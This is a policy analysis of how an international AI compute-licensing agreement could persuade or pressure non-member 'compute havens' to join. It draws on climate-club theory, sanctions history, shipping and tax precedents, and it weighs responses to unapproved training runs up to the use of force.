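Once a state joins, inspectors can enter its data centers, and members no longer have to guess from satellite images what the chips are doing. An offer of chips and trade would probably bring in most potential hosts. The last few would require much larger offers, because each state that joins leaves more business for those that stay out. Members would therefore do better to make unlicensed training less profitable everywhere than to outbid unlicensed developers in one country after another.

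### The host state's choice

Suppose five non-members together earn $1.5 billion a year in rent, fees and taxes from unlicensed training, split equally. One of them is deciding whether to join the agreement. The amounts in the table are invented to show how the choice works.

| Illustrative value, $ million a year | Joins | Stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Income from unlicensed training | 0 | 300 |
| New AI chips | 250 | 0 |
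| Better trade terms | 100 | 0 |
| Security ties | 50 | 0 |
| Cost of licensing and inspections | −40 | 0 |
| Total | 360 | 300 |

The value of new chips is what the state could earn from licensed work on them. It gets none if it stays out, because members withhold chips from states that do not license. On these numbers the state gains $60 million a year by joining, but any one of these changes would reverse that:

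- It can buy the same chips as a non-member. Staying out is then worth $550 million.
- A supplier outside the agreement, most likely China, sells it chips that are half as valuable. Staying out is then worth $425 million.
- It would keep its trade terms and security ties either way. Staying out is then worth $450 million.

If members paid for the licensing and inspections, joining would be worth $400 million, which is not enough to outweigh any of the three.

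The UAE already has much of what the table lists as benefits for members, including license-free access to American chips for its approved companies. A state that already had all of those benefits would get $700 million a year outside the agreement and $360 million inside it. The United States could change the UAE's calculation only by making some of the UAE's privileges depend on membership.

### Why the last state to stay out may gain most

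If one of the five states joins and its customers move to the other four, each of the four earns $375 million. That is more than the $360 million membership offers, so none of them joins. A state that became the only haven would earn the whole $1.5 billion, and members would have to offer it more than four times the original package to get it to join.

This assumes that the remaining havens have enough chips for every customer. An embargo would limit how many customers they could take, although scarcity would also let them charge more. By the same arithmetic, members would do better to shrink the whole market. If they could cut it by 80%, to $300 million, even the last haven would earn less than it would by joining.

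The table leaves out the harm that an unlicensed model might do, and a small host has little reason to count it. Economists call this free-riding, which means benefiting from other countries' efforts without contributing. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) shows how strong the incentive to free-ride is for carbon emissions. In a simple version of its model, a country acting alone sets a carbon price equal to the worldwide damage from a ton of emissions multiplied by the country's share of world output. The average across real countries is only about 12% of the efficient price.

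If unlicensed training caused an expected $10 billion of harm a year, spread across states in proportion to economic output, a host with 0.5% of world output would bear $50 million of it. Joining the agreement might not spare the host even that, since the developer could move to another haven.

### What climate clubs and treaty theory suggest

Nordhaus finds that climate coalitions without penalties stay very small. As more countries join, each member has to do more, and leaving becomes more tempting. If the countries are identical, only coalitions of two or three members are stable. Nordhaus therefore proposes a club whose members agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on everything they import from non-members.

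In one worked example, all other rich countries have joined, the carbon price is $25 a ton, and the United States is deciding whether to join. Without a tariff, it loses $1.2 billion a year by joining and gains $7 billion by staying out. With a 4% tariff, it gains $35.5 billion by joining and loses $8.6 billion by staying out. The gain from joining comes mostly from taxing imports from the remaining non-members.

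Nordhaus then simulated 15 regions with four carbon prices and eleven tariff rates. No region joined when the tariff was zero. At $25 a ton, a 3% tariff was enough to achieve all the possible gains from cooperation. At $100 a ton, even a 10% tariff did not get every region to join, and with medium tariffs the world's average carbon price ended up lower than with a target of $50. Most countries preferred to pay the tariff, and with so few members the tariff did little damage. A licensing agreement could fail in the same way. The low ceilings in the MIRI drafts are much more demanding for a host than Belfield's proposal, and if they kept enough countries out, the penalty for staying out would do little damage.

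The model assumes that non-members do not retaliate. It also relies on a tariff that benefits the countries that impose it. A chip embargo costs its members sales, so they will be more tempted to make exceptions.

In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, economist Scott Barrett explains that trade sanctions can turn the decision to join a treaty into a coordination game, in which each country prefers to join if enough others do. A host would worry much more about a threat from most of its customers than about one from three small markets. In *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements*, Barrett (1997) finds that a credible threat may sustain full cooperation if the treaty also has a minimum participation clause. Every country then joins, so none has to restrict trade. A licensing agreement could be written to take effect only once the five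 main chip suppliers and, say, two-thirds of the world's import market had ratified it.

Penalties of this kind work against the last haven's advantage, because it faces all the other countries at once. In the example, it would have to lose more than $1.14 billion a year in trade for joining to be the better choice. A state that sells members $50 billion of goods a year would pass that threshold if a tariff cost it 3% of their value, or $1.5 billion. A poor or isolated state with few exports would lose little.

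Eichner and Pethig (2015), in *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, find that an embargo on free riders can be unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive, depending partly on how much the countries differ. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. But trade threats sometimes work. After the United States broke trade rules with its 2002 steel tariffs, the European Union prepared tariffs on products such as Florida citrus fruit, and President Bush withdrew the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to begin.

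The climate comparison overstates how well licensing would work with partial membership. The world gets a large part of the benefit if countries with two-thirds of emissions cut them, but if two-thirds of potential hosts license training, a developer can still take a whole run to one of the others. This also limits how far members can relax the rules for reluctant states. Iverson (2024) extends the climate club with a second tier of countries that only have to match a fixed fraction of the first tier's carbon price. Under this arrangement, emission cuts are four and a half times what countries would make without coordination. A second tier in a licensing agreement could have less paperwork, but a higher limit on unapproved runs would make it the obvious place to train.

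### Terms that members could offer

Members could let a host keep its data centers and license them at their current sites. Gulf governments would care about this because they have committed so much money. Chavez estimates that Stargate UAE could cost about $14.4 billion and HUMAIN's project with Nvidia up to $6.4 billion. Under a license, the state would still own the buildings, employ the staff and collect the taxes. It would have to give up unapproved training runs and admit inspectors, but it could keep most of its customers if they were willing to apply for approval.

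A guaranteed supply of chips would be worth more, but both sides have reason to doubt the guarantee. American chip rules have changed several times since January 2025, so a host would want a treaty commitment with compensation if deliveries stopped. Members would worry that a state might join, collect its chips and leave. To limit that risk, they could deliver chips every quarter, after a clean inspection. The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes requiring a withdrawing state to spend 12 months helping to neutralize its large clusters. Small deliveries would protect members better, because a government determined to cheat could ignore that requirement.

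Control over chip deliveries can also be compared to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognizes five nuclear-weapon states and forbids everyone else to acquire the weapons. Belfield concedes that a chip agreement might also be called unfair, and expects the UAE and Saudi Arabia to resent limits on their imports. A licensing agreement is fairer on paper if American and Chinese developers need approval too, but applying the same rule to everyone would preserve the lead of countries that already have most of the chips. To address this, members would have to reserve part of new production for states that have few chips, and let those states use the chips for the same kinds of work as the leading countries do.

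For a state without a data center, a share of computing time would be more useful than a chip quota. The MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests access to members' clusters for socially beneficial uses. One percent of a cluster of 29,000 H100s is 290 chips, or about 2.5 million chip-hours a year, which would cost members only about $5 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. The offer would also be safe, because the chips would stay in a supervised building. The state would still need approval for large runs, because 290 H100s can reach 10^24 FLOP in 100 days.

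Another reason for such an offer, according to Gomes, is that most countries cannot train advanced models, so models with published weights are one of their main ways to build their own AI industry. If governments restrict access without providing an alternative, people turn to unofficial tools and unsupervised foreign providers. Gomes expects subsidized access to monitored clouds to keep more of this activity visible to auditors.

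Small states also have good reason to worry about the cost of membership. They would need licensing staff and secure systems even if they hosted only one or two large clusters, and would have to help monitor states outside the agreement. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects these costs to make them hesitate, and wants rich members to share the costs and do most of the early monitoring. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, rich countries similarly paid poor ones to reduce their emissions. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett argues that the hard part was getting the rich countries to keep paying. An agreement should therefore set contributions by formula rather than rely on annual pledges.

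Of the terms members could offer, a say in the thresholds would require them to give up the most control. A host that spends billions on a data center will fear that the United States and China might later lower the limit and make its business illegal. One safeguard would be to require two majorities for any permanent change, one among states with advanced AI industries and one among the rest. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, does something similar by giving environmental, social and economic groups equal votes. Requiring two majorities would slow changes, which is a drawback because better algorithms may require the limit to fall by a factor of three or more each year. Members could agree on a formula for routine reductions when a state joins, so that it would know what to expect, and vote only on departures from the formula.

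Negotiating a different price with each state would be a mistake. If members paid most to countries with large unlicensed clusters, other countries would have a reason to build them. Nordhaus adds that coalitions that bargain over shares are unstable. If three countries have agreed to take 100 each, two of them can switch to a deal that gives them 110 each and leaves the third with 80. A published list of terms, with extra help based on income, would avoid most of these problems.

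### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the most complete plan for tying trade to AI oversight. It proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify whole jurisdictions by checking whether each state had adopted the required laws and could enforce them. Each state's own regulator would oversee the companies.

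The suggested standards come close to a facility-licensing agreement. Each state would issue three kinds of license:

- One for each frontier model above a set size, with 10^24 FLOP as an example. Before training, the developer would tell the regulator about the procedure, the data and the hardware, and either it or an outside party would assess the risks.
- One for companies that train with more than a certain amount of computing power. They would have to show good security and a record of following the rules.
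- One for data centers and their operators above a certain size, such as 1,000 chips. Operators would account for every chip they bought, report customers who train frontier models, and refuse service to unlicensed companies and projects.

Certified states would refuse to import products that use AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to export chips and other AI inputs to them. The strictest version makes both bans a condition of certification, so a state that kept trading with havens would lose its own access to members' markets. Governments usually hesitate to punish a violator because each hopes another will do it, but this rule would make punishment the default unless they coordinated to avoid it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that this version would be harder to launch and could unravel if a few key markets left.

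A state that could not afford its own regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor companies on its behalf, and would still impose any penalties itself. This would help small states, but large AI powers would probably keep their own regulators, partly to stop trade secrets from reaching rivals through international inspectors. The board would include both advanced and less advanced AI states. The report suggests the IAEA as a possible model, because its board reserves seats for the countries currently most advanced in nuclear technology. A similar rule for AI would let a rising state gain influence, but it would also give the most say to states that already have the chips. Requiring decisions to win a second majority, among the other states, would fit well here.

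The plan borrows from aviation and banking. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits countries' safety oversight, and the United States can bar airlines from countries that fall short. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) publicly lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. The share of countries that comply with FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. This rise is good evidence that outside pressure can change laws, but weaker evidence about money laundering, which, as Trager and colleagues note, is hard to measure.

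A state could pass the IAIO's audit and still train a dangerous model, because the proposal excludes AI built under direct state authority for the military or intelligence services. A government could avoid review by putting its program under the defense ministry. The agreement would need to cover military and intelligence training runs separately, or at least require the state to declare the clusters used for them.

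### How an import ban would reach a model from a haven

Suppose a company trains an unapproved model in a haven and wants to earn back the cost of a 29,000-chip cluster. Its first customers might be businesses in member states paying to use the model online. Members could ban those purchases and tell banks and app stores not to handle them. Some individuals would get around the ban, but a hospital or car company would have too much to lose by breaking it.

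The company might instead sell the model to a software firm in a member state. That firm would have to show where each AI component in its product was trained, perhaps by giving the training run's approval number. An auditor could check the number with the licensing authority. This would work best for large suppliers, which already keep records for customers and regulators.

Members would find it much harder to trace the model's use if a factory in a third country designed a machine part with it, because the part looks the same however it was designed. Barrett describes a similar problem with border carbon taxes, since two identical products from the same country can have caused very different emissions. Members could demand records from manufacturers but would mostly have to trust them. A developer in a member state could also train its own model on the outputs of the haven's model, and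 the new model would contain none of the original weights.

If the company publishes the weights, members may have no sale to block. Gomes reports that by 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and that free programs let people run compressed versions of such models on home computers. Members could still forbid companies to use an unapproved model in their products, which would reduce its commercial value. But members could not get the copies back, and a government that paid for the training might not care about sales.

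An import ban also has no effect on a model that stays in the haven. A state that uses its model for surveillance, weapons research or its own civil service isn't exporting anything that members could refuse. Nordhaus points out the same weakness in tariffs based on the carbon content of imports. The United States exports less than 1% of its electricity, so such a tariff would have almost no effect on its coal-fired power stations. A uniform tariff on all of a haven's exports would affect a state that keeps its model at home, provided it sells something else to members.

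The broader penalty carries more legal risk. Trager and colleagues think restrictions on AI products could be compatible with the rules of the World Trade Organization, which allow exceptions for safety and essential security. A panel might still ask whether the ban served its purpose and whether a milder one would have been enough. It would be hard to show that a ban served its purpose if people could easily avoid it by downloading the weights. Nordhaus thinks a uniform tariff would conflict with current trade law and proposes amending that law. Several environmental treaties restrict members' trade with non-members only in the goods those treaties cover. Shepherd (2014), in *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla*, lists the Montreal Protocol and the conventions on endangered species and hazardous waste.

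Trade can also serve as a reward. *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2022) finds that countries that liberalized trade tended to ratify amendments to the Montreal Protocol faster. This is only an association, but it suggests that members could include AI licensing in ordinary trade agreements, which may offer a host other benefits.

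### Inspecting ships in port

Shipping shows how countries can regulate a haven's customers without the haven's consent. The state whose flag a ship flies is mainly responsible for the ship's safety, and some states that offer flags of convenience used to do very little about it. But ships have to unload somewhere, and a port state can inspect them when they arrive.

In 1982 a group of European countries agreed to coordinate these inspections under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, which Canada later joined. Ships from countries that have not ratified the safety conventions get no better treatment than others. Inspectors can detain an unsafe ship until the owner repairs it, and ports can ban ships after repeated detentions. The members publish white, grey and black lists of flags and inspect ships with poor records more often. A shipowner who registers under a flag with a poor record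 therefore faces delays and extra expense, even if the registration itself is cheaper.

The share of inspections under the Paris agreement that ended in detention fell from about 9.5% in 2000 to about 3% in 2019, though it has since risen to around 4%. Newer ships and pressure from insurers probably account for some of the improvement. More tellingly, Liberia and the Marshall Islands have both earned places on the white list while still attracting foreign owners with low taxes. Cambodia, whose flag had a very poor record, closed its registry to foreign ships in 2016.

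Members could do the equivalent for AI by requiring proof of an approved training run before anyone could sell a model in their markets. The haven would not have to agree, and members would not have to send inspectors into its territory, which its government could object to. But port inspection works only on ships that call at members' ports, and hundreds of old tankers now carry sanctioned oil between countries that make few checks. Members would likewise never inspect a model that a haven trains for its own use or for another non-member.

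### The global minimum tax

More than 135 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15% for multinational companies with annual revenue of at least €750 million. If such a company reports $100 million of profit on an island that taxes it at 5%, the island collects $5 million, and the parent company's home country can collect the missing $10 million. If the home country does not, other countries where the group operates can. The company gains nothing from the low rate, so the island might as well charge 15% and collect the $10 million itself.

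Several low-tax countries came to that conclusion. Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax, introduced a 15% tax on large multinationals in January 2025, and the UAE brought in a 15% top-up tax the same month. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that hosted the negotiations, estimated in 2024 that the share of multinationals' profit taxed below 15% would fall from about 36% to 7%. It expected governments to collect an extra $155 billion to $192 billion a year. The real effect may be smaller than these projections.

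A licensing agreement could copy this incentive. Members would review any model trained in a haven before it entered their markets, charge the developer for the review, and make it at least as slow and strict as approval at home. The developer would save nothing by going abroad. The haven could keep the fees and the business if it licensed training itself, as Bermuda now keeps the tax. This would shrink the whole market for unlicensed training, which leads the last haven to join in the earlier example.

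The comparison with tax fails when the training itself is dangerous. A tax office can fix the problem by collecting the money years later, but a review at the border happens after the weights exist. The review would deter a company that trains for profit but would do little to stop a developer that wants the model for other reasons.

The minimum tax also shows that a major power can win an exemption for its companies. After the United States threatened to retaliate with taxes, the G7 agreed in June 2025 to exempt American companies from the rules that let other countries collect the missing tax. The wider group of participating countries accepted a version of this in January 2026. Low-tax countries can still tax American companies' local profits, but if one chooses not to, other countries can no longer use those rules to collect the difference. If American developers got a similar exemption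 from run approvals, a haven could go back to competing for their business.

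## Responding to a cluster that trains without approval

Membership terms and market rules cannot stop a training run that is already under way. A cluster of 29,000 H100s can finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 100 days, and most penalties governments use against each other take longer than that to work. Members can act fast enough mainly when the developer has people on their territory, or when the members agreed on a response before the run began.

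### How long each response takes

The table lists seven responses from mildest to most severe. The times are rough estimates.

| Response | Legal basis | Who can carry it out | Time to affect a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation and a demand for access | None needed, but the host need not agree | Any member | One to three weeks for a reply |
| End to chip supply and servicing | Members' export laws | Chip-making members | Days to impose, a year or more to weaken a running cluster |
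| Action against the developer | Criminal and sanctions law where it has staff, money or suppliers | Those states | Days |
| Sanctions on the host | Security Council decision or members' own laws | All states, or willing members | Months to years |
| Secondary sanctions | Law of the state that imposes them, often disputed abroad | Mainly the United States | Three to six months to start, perhaps two years to change a policy |
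| Disruption | Doubtful against a non-member | A few capable states | Immediate, after preparation of unknown length |
| Armed force | Security Council authorization or self-defense | A few militaries | Hours, after a decision that may take months |

Larger clusters leave even less time. The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE could finish the same run in about three weeks.

### Consultation and a demand for access

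Under both MIRI texts, a member accused of a violation by another member must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation is inadequate, the governing council can call a challenge inspection, and the accused state then has 24 hours to let inspectors in. Officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. If the council votes promptly, all this takes about a week. Scher and colleagues modeled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for an explanation. They hope the five-day deadline is short enough that members will wait for a ruling before acting on their own.

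A non-member has none of these duties, so the council can only ask it for information. A host that sends an incomplete reply every two weeks could stall for more than half of a 100-day training run with four letters. Members should therefore set a single deadline and decide beforehand what they will do when it passes. The request is still worth making, because a later penalty will look fairer if the host had a chance to explain.

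### Ending chip supply and servicing

The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It requires members to help with, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to dissuade non-members from developing superintelligence. It also allows only members to own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. That clause cannot bind a non-member, but members can enforce part of it by refusing to sell those chips to non-members. Members would also need authorization to sell a non-member any other chip made with a 28-nanometer process or better, including the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. Belfield's agreement would not restrict those sales.

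Cutting off supply does little to a cluster that is already running. If a tenth of its chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, it would lose less than 3% of them in 100 days. Manufacturers can also stop repairs and software updates, but an operator can put off most updates for three months and will probably have stocked spare parts. A cutoff does make it harder for the host to expand the site or replace it later, unless China delivers chips instead.

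### Acting against the developer

A member can act within days if the people running the job are its citizens or work from its territory. It can order them to stop and prosecute those who refuse. Losing several experienced engineers could delay or halt the run, although AI agents may increasingly be able to replace them. The member must already have a law against unapproved runs abroad, since courts generally will not punish people for something that was legal when they did it. It should also promise not to prosecute engineers who stop by a certain date and report what they know. Otherwise they may decide they are safer staying in the haven.

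Members have less financial leverage once the run has started, because the developer has already paid roughly $900 million for the chips. The run's 100,000 megawatt-hours of electricity would cost about $7 million at $70 per megawatt-hour, which the host government or a single rich backer could cover. Freezing the developer's accounts and warning its suppliers would achieve far more while it was still ordering hardware. If the developer is the host government and employs only its own citizens, members have almost nobody to act against.

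### Sanctions on the host and its partners

The UN Security Council can order every state to cut economic ties with a country. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the council imposed an almost complete trade embargo within four days. Iraq still had not withdrawn when an American-led coalition went to war more than five months later. Any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto a sanctions order. Without an order, members of the licensing agreement can restrict only their own trade, and the state hosting the cluster can look for other customers.

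Secondary sanctions penalize companies in third countries that do business with the target. At the end of 2011, the United States threatened to cut foreign banks off from its financial system if they dealt with Iran's central bank. Iran's oil exports roughly halved over the next two years. In November 2013, 23 months after the threat, Iran accepted interim limits on its nuclear program. That is about seven times as long as a 100-day training run. When the United States left the later nuclear deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions, it gave foreign companies 90 or 180 days to end their business in Iran.

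The European Union considered US secondary sanctions on Iran an overreach and forbade its companies to comply with them. Most large European companies left Iran anyway to protect their American business, but small Chinese refiners that did little business in dollars kept buying Iranian oil. A compute haven whose customers also did little business in dollars could hold out for a long time.

Members could save months by passing the sanctions law in advance and making the penalties automatic when a host refuses an inspection. They would also have to accept losses of their own. The UAE, for example, invests so much in the United States that its government might reasonably doubt an American threat to cut ties. Sanctions that come too late for one training run could still discourage the next, and a ban on the finished model would reduce what the developer can earn from it.

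### Disruption, force and the UN Charter

Disruption here means interference that stops a site from working without an open military attack. If it succeeds, it takes effect at once, but a state may need months or years to prepare, and few states can do it. Outsiders also may not know for sure whether it worked, because the host may hide the damage or the recovery.

The UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against another state, with two exceptions. The Security Council can authorize force to maintain international peace, and a state can defend itself if an armed attack occurs. Many governments and lawyers accept that a state may act shortly before an attack that is clearly coming. Far fewer accept force against a danger that might appear later. Training a model is not an armed attack, so a government claiming self-defense would have to show that the finished model would soon be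 used in one. That would be very hard to show if the developer says it is building an office assistant to sell.

Disrupting a cluster can count as a use of force if it causes enough damage, and milder interference may still violate the host state's sovereignty. A state may take limited countermeasures when another state breaks an obligation toward it. But a state outside the agreement has no obligation to license training, so an unapproved run alone would not justify countermeasures.

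### Protective Actions in the MIRI drafts

Article XII of both MIRI texts tries to widen this legal space. It argues that self-defense may require pre-emptive action because superintelligence would threaten everyone and could arrive quickly. A member may take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that any state or group, inside or outside the agreement, is working on superintelligence or about to start. These actions range from cyber operations and chip seizures to military strikes, and they must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, members must first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council.

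The article also has safeguards against abuse. A member that acts must state publicly what it is targeting, why, and under what conditions it will stop. It may not seize territory or use the action to change the host's government. It must stop once inspectors certify that the activity has ended or the host gives up the chips. Other members promise not to retaliate or treat the action as aggression. The council reviews each action and can call for sanctions on a member that acted without good reason.

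That review comes afterward, so one member could start a war without asking the others. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the council would at first consist of the United States and China, two of the states most able to use force.

The promise not to retaliate binds only members. A non-member could defend itself against an armed attack, and its allies could help. Where the agreement conflicts with the UN Charter, the Charter prevails, so members cannot make a strike on a non-member legal by agreeing that it is.

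The threshold for action is also very low. The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence, so even an unapproved run at a half-megawatt site could qualify. The proportionality requirement should rule out bombing such a site, but the member that wants to act would be the first to judge what is proportionate.

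Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar agreements usually leave such threats unstated. They spell them out because they consider deterrence essential and because written conditions may prevent misuse. That argument is fair between members, but for a government deciding whether to join, the same article is an explicit threat, since a state that later withdraws remains subject to it.

### Deterring states by threatening their AI projects

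*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that deterrence will develop without a licensing agreement. It expects major powers to threaten to disable each other's most dangerous AI projects, because none could safely let a rival become dominant. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and compares it to nuclear deterrence. It presents MAIM as a description of a situation that may soon exist, with suggestions for keeping it stable, and not as a call for attacks.

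Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that states should mainly deter "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems conduct AI research without human help. States would communicate which steps they consider unacceptable, respond in stages, and gradually add inspections. In their view, the threat makes a later treaty possible, because rivals are unlikely to accept a voluntary halt that nobody can enforce.

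Critics raise several problems, many of which Hendrycks and Khoja address:

- Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and colleagues argue that a state has little reason to stop, because it loses its project either way. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat still forces a rival to spend money on protection and may push it toward less dangerous research.
- David Abecassis, a co-author of the MIRI agreement, thinks a recursion could take days or weeks, which would be too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give them months or years.
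- Jason Ross Arnold points out that states cannot see each other's progress well, and that a sudden advance could take them by surprise. Hendrycks and Khoja agree but say this is true of any race to superintelligence.
- *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* argues that the scheme has no Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no side would gain by changing its own. The author expects miscalculation instead of stability.
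- According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), AI projects would need security good enough to keep models from terrorists but weak enough for rival states to see their progress and interfere. Governments may also be too slow to develop the means to carry out the threat.
- If projects became well protected against other interference, only missile threats would remain, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers dangerously unstable.

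Rehman's objection is weaker for a compute haven whose chips would be at risk. Suppose the host's cluster is worth $900 million and an attack would destroy it before the run ended. If the host stops the run, it can use the chips for other work. If it continues with a 90% chance of an attack, it comes out ahead on average only if the model is worth more than $8.1 billion. At a 50% chance, the model only has to be worth more than $900 million, so the threat has to be very believable to deter the host. The threat would be a much weaker deterrent if the host expected only an interruption that left the chips intact.

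MAIM was designed for a contest between great powers, and much of it does not apply to a haven. A small host cannot credibly threaten its opponents' AI projects, so deterrence would not be mutual. An ordinary unapproved run also would not cross the recursion line. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that frontier data centers are too large and hot to put underground easily, but a 42 MW site might fit there.

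### What nuclear enforcement has achieved

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan after their tests in 1998 but lifted most of them within about three years. In 2008 nuclear suppliers agreed to sell India civilian technology, although it had kept its weapons. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that the treaty probably still limited the number of nuclear states. But a state that accepted a few years of penalties could eventually expect its partners to resume cooperation, and a compute haven might expect the same.

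North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions five days after the test and tightened them repeatedly, but North Korea kept building weapons.

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, before it began operating. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack as a violation of the UN Charter. The strike removed the reactor as a potential source of plutonium, but Iraq then secretly built up a larger program to enrich uranium, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Historians disagree about how close Iraq was to deciding on a weapon before the attack, so the strike may have delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Iraq want one more.

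The inspectors who came after the Gulf War dismantled most of what they found. When Iraq obstructed them, the United States and Britain bombed it for four days in December 1998. The inspectors had left just beforehand and did not return for almost four years.

Other states have tried nearly everything on the list against Iran. Stuxnet, a computer program that the United States and Israel reportedly developed, destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges in 2010, but enrichment continued. Years of sanctions contributed to the 2015 deal, under which Iran limited enrichment and accepted closer inspection. The United States abandoned the deal in 2018, and Iran later far exceeded the deal's limits. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, destroying or badly damaging all of its known working enrichment plants.

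The bombing also left inspectors knowing much less about Iran's nuclear program. Iran had declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to visit it the next day, when the attacks began. Seventeen months later, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Associated Press' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026) reports that the agency also had no information on Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium.

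A new war began on 28 February 2026, and attackers hit Iran's nuclear sites again, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that in November the United States and three European governments were still demanding that Iran readmit inspectors to the sites bombed in 2025. The strikes did more physical damage than sanctions had, but only the 2015 deal both limited the program and let outsiders monitor it well.

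### Iranian attacks on Gulf data centers

On 1 March, during the 2026 war, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) cites Amazon's account of the damage. Two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE region went offline. The Uptime Institute called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider (one of the very largest), according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

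*Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) describes how banking and payment services failed after the attacks. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they attacked Amazon because it supported the American military. *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (w.media, 2026) reports that drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again later that month. Cruise missiles hit the region some months afterward.

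In September, Amazon announced that it could not restore data stored only in one of the UAE zones. Its Bahrain region was effectively offline. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. A developer could likewise protect a training run by keeping a copy elsewhere. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 2 terabytes and fit on a portable drive, although the copy needed to resume training is several times larger. If a strike destroyed the data center, the developer would need another cluster but would not have to restart training from the beginning.

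Commercial tenants became more cautious. By September, OpenAI had not signed a lease for its expected fifth of the UAE's 5-gigawatt campus, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. The report does not establish that the attacks caused the delay. Washington was less hesitant. Freifeld reports that it eased chip export rules for the UAE only four months after the first attacks. The danger of attack may therefore keep private developers out of the Gulf without deterring a host government that wants its own models.

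### Whether members should use force

The best argument for force is that only disruption or an attack can stop the run within days if the developer has no ties to members. If a finished model were likely to kill millions of people, it would be irresponsible to wait two years for sanctions to work. Scher and colleagues add that some leaders may wrongly believe that a recklessly built superintelligence would benefit them, and that lesser threats may not change their minds.

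Members of the agreement who considered attacking a suspected cluster would rarely be sure that it was training a model. A mistaken attack could disrupt a country's banks and hospitals. Even an attack on the right target would leave the researchers' knowledge and any saved copies of the model intact. The Iraqi and Iranian cases suggest that the host would then hide what remained and keep inspectors out.

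The host might also retaliate. Iran responded to the 2026 attacks by striking several neighbors and blocking trade through the Strait of Hormuz, which caused a worldwide fuel crisis. Members would not risk that kind of war with China, so they would use force only against weaker states. That would make it hard to present the agreement as a fair rule for everyone.

These objections are decisive for a run that merely exceeds the licensing limit. The limit is a precaution, and most models above it may turn out to be harmless. Members should require much stronger evidence for force than for other penalties, including specific evidence that the developer or its model is about to cause mass harm. They should also seek Security Council approval, even if they expect a veto, because they would have to show their evidence in the debate.

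### From discovery to decision at a 40 MW site

Suppose a licensing agreement with a limit of 10^25 FLOP is in force in 2028. A company in a non-member state has refitted a factory with 40 MW of AI hardware, or about 27,600 H100s, and wants to train a model with 10^26 FLOP. At 40% efficiency, the cluster does 9.4 × 10^23 FLOP a day, so the run takes 106 days. Several of the company's engineers are citizens of member states. The dates are invented, and the members in this example act fairly quickly.

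| Date in 2028 | FLOP completed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January | 0 | Analysts report a building with cooling for 30 to 50 MW |
| 24 January | 0 | A technical panel confirms the size, and members ask for an explanation and a visit within two weeks |
| 7 February | 0 | The host calls the site a commercial cloud and refuses the visit; members stop chip sales and servicing |
| 1 March | 0 | The run begins without members' knowledge |
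| 12 March | 1.0 × 10^25 | The run passes the limit |
| 20 March | 1.8 × 10^25 | An engineer reports the run to a member government |
| 3 April | 3.1 × 10^25 | The panel is highly confident about the size and the company, and moderately confident about the run |
| 5 April | 3.3 × 10^25 | Two members order their citizens to stop work and freeze the company's accounts |
| 14 April | 4.2 × 10^25 | The members' council meets to decide what to do next |
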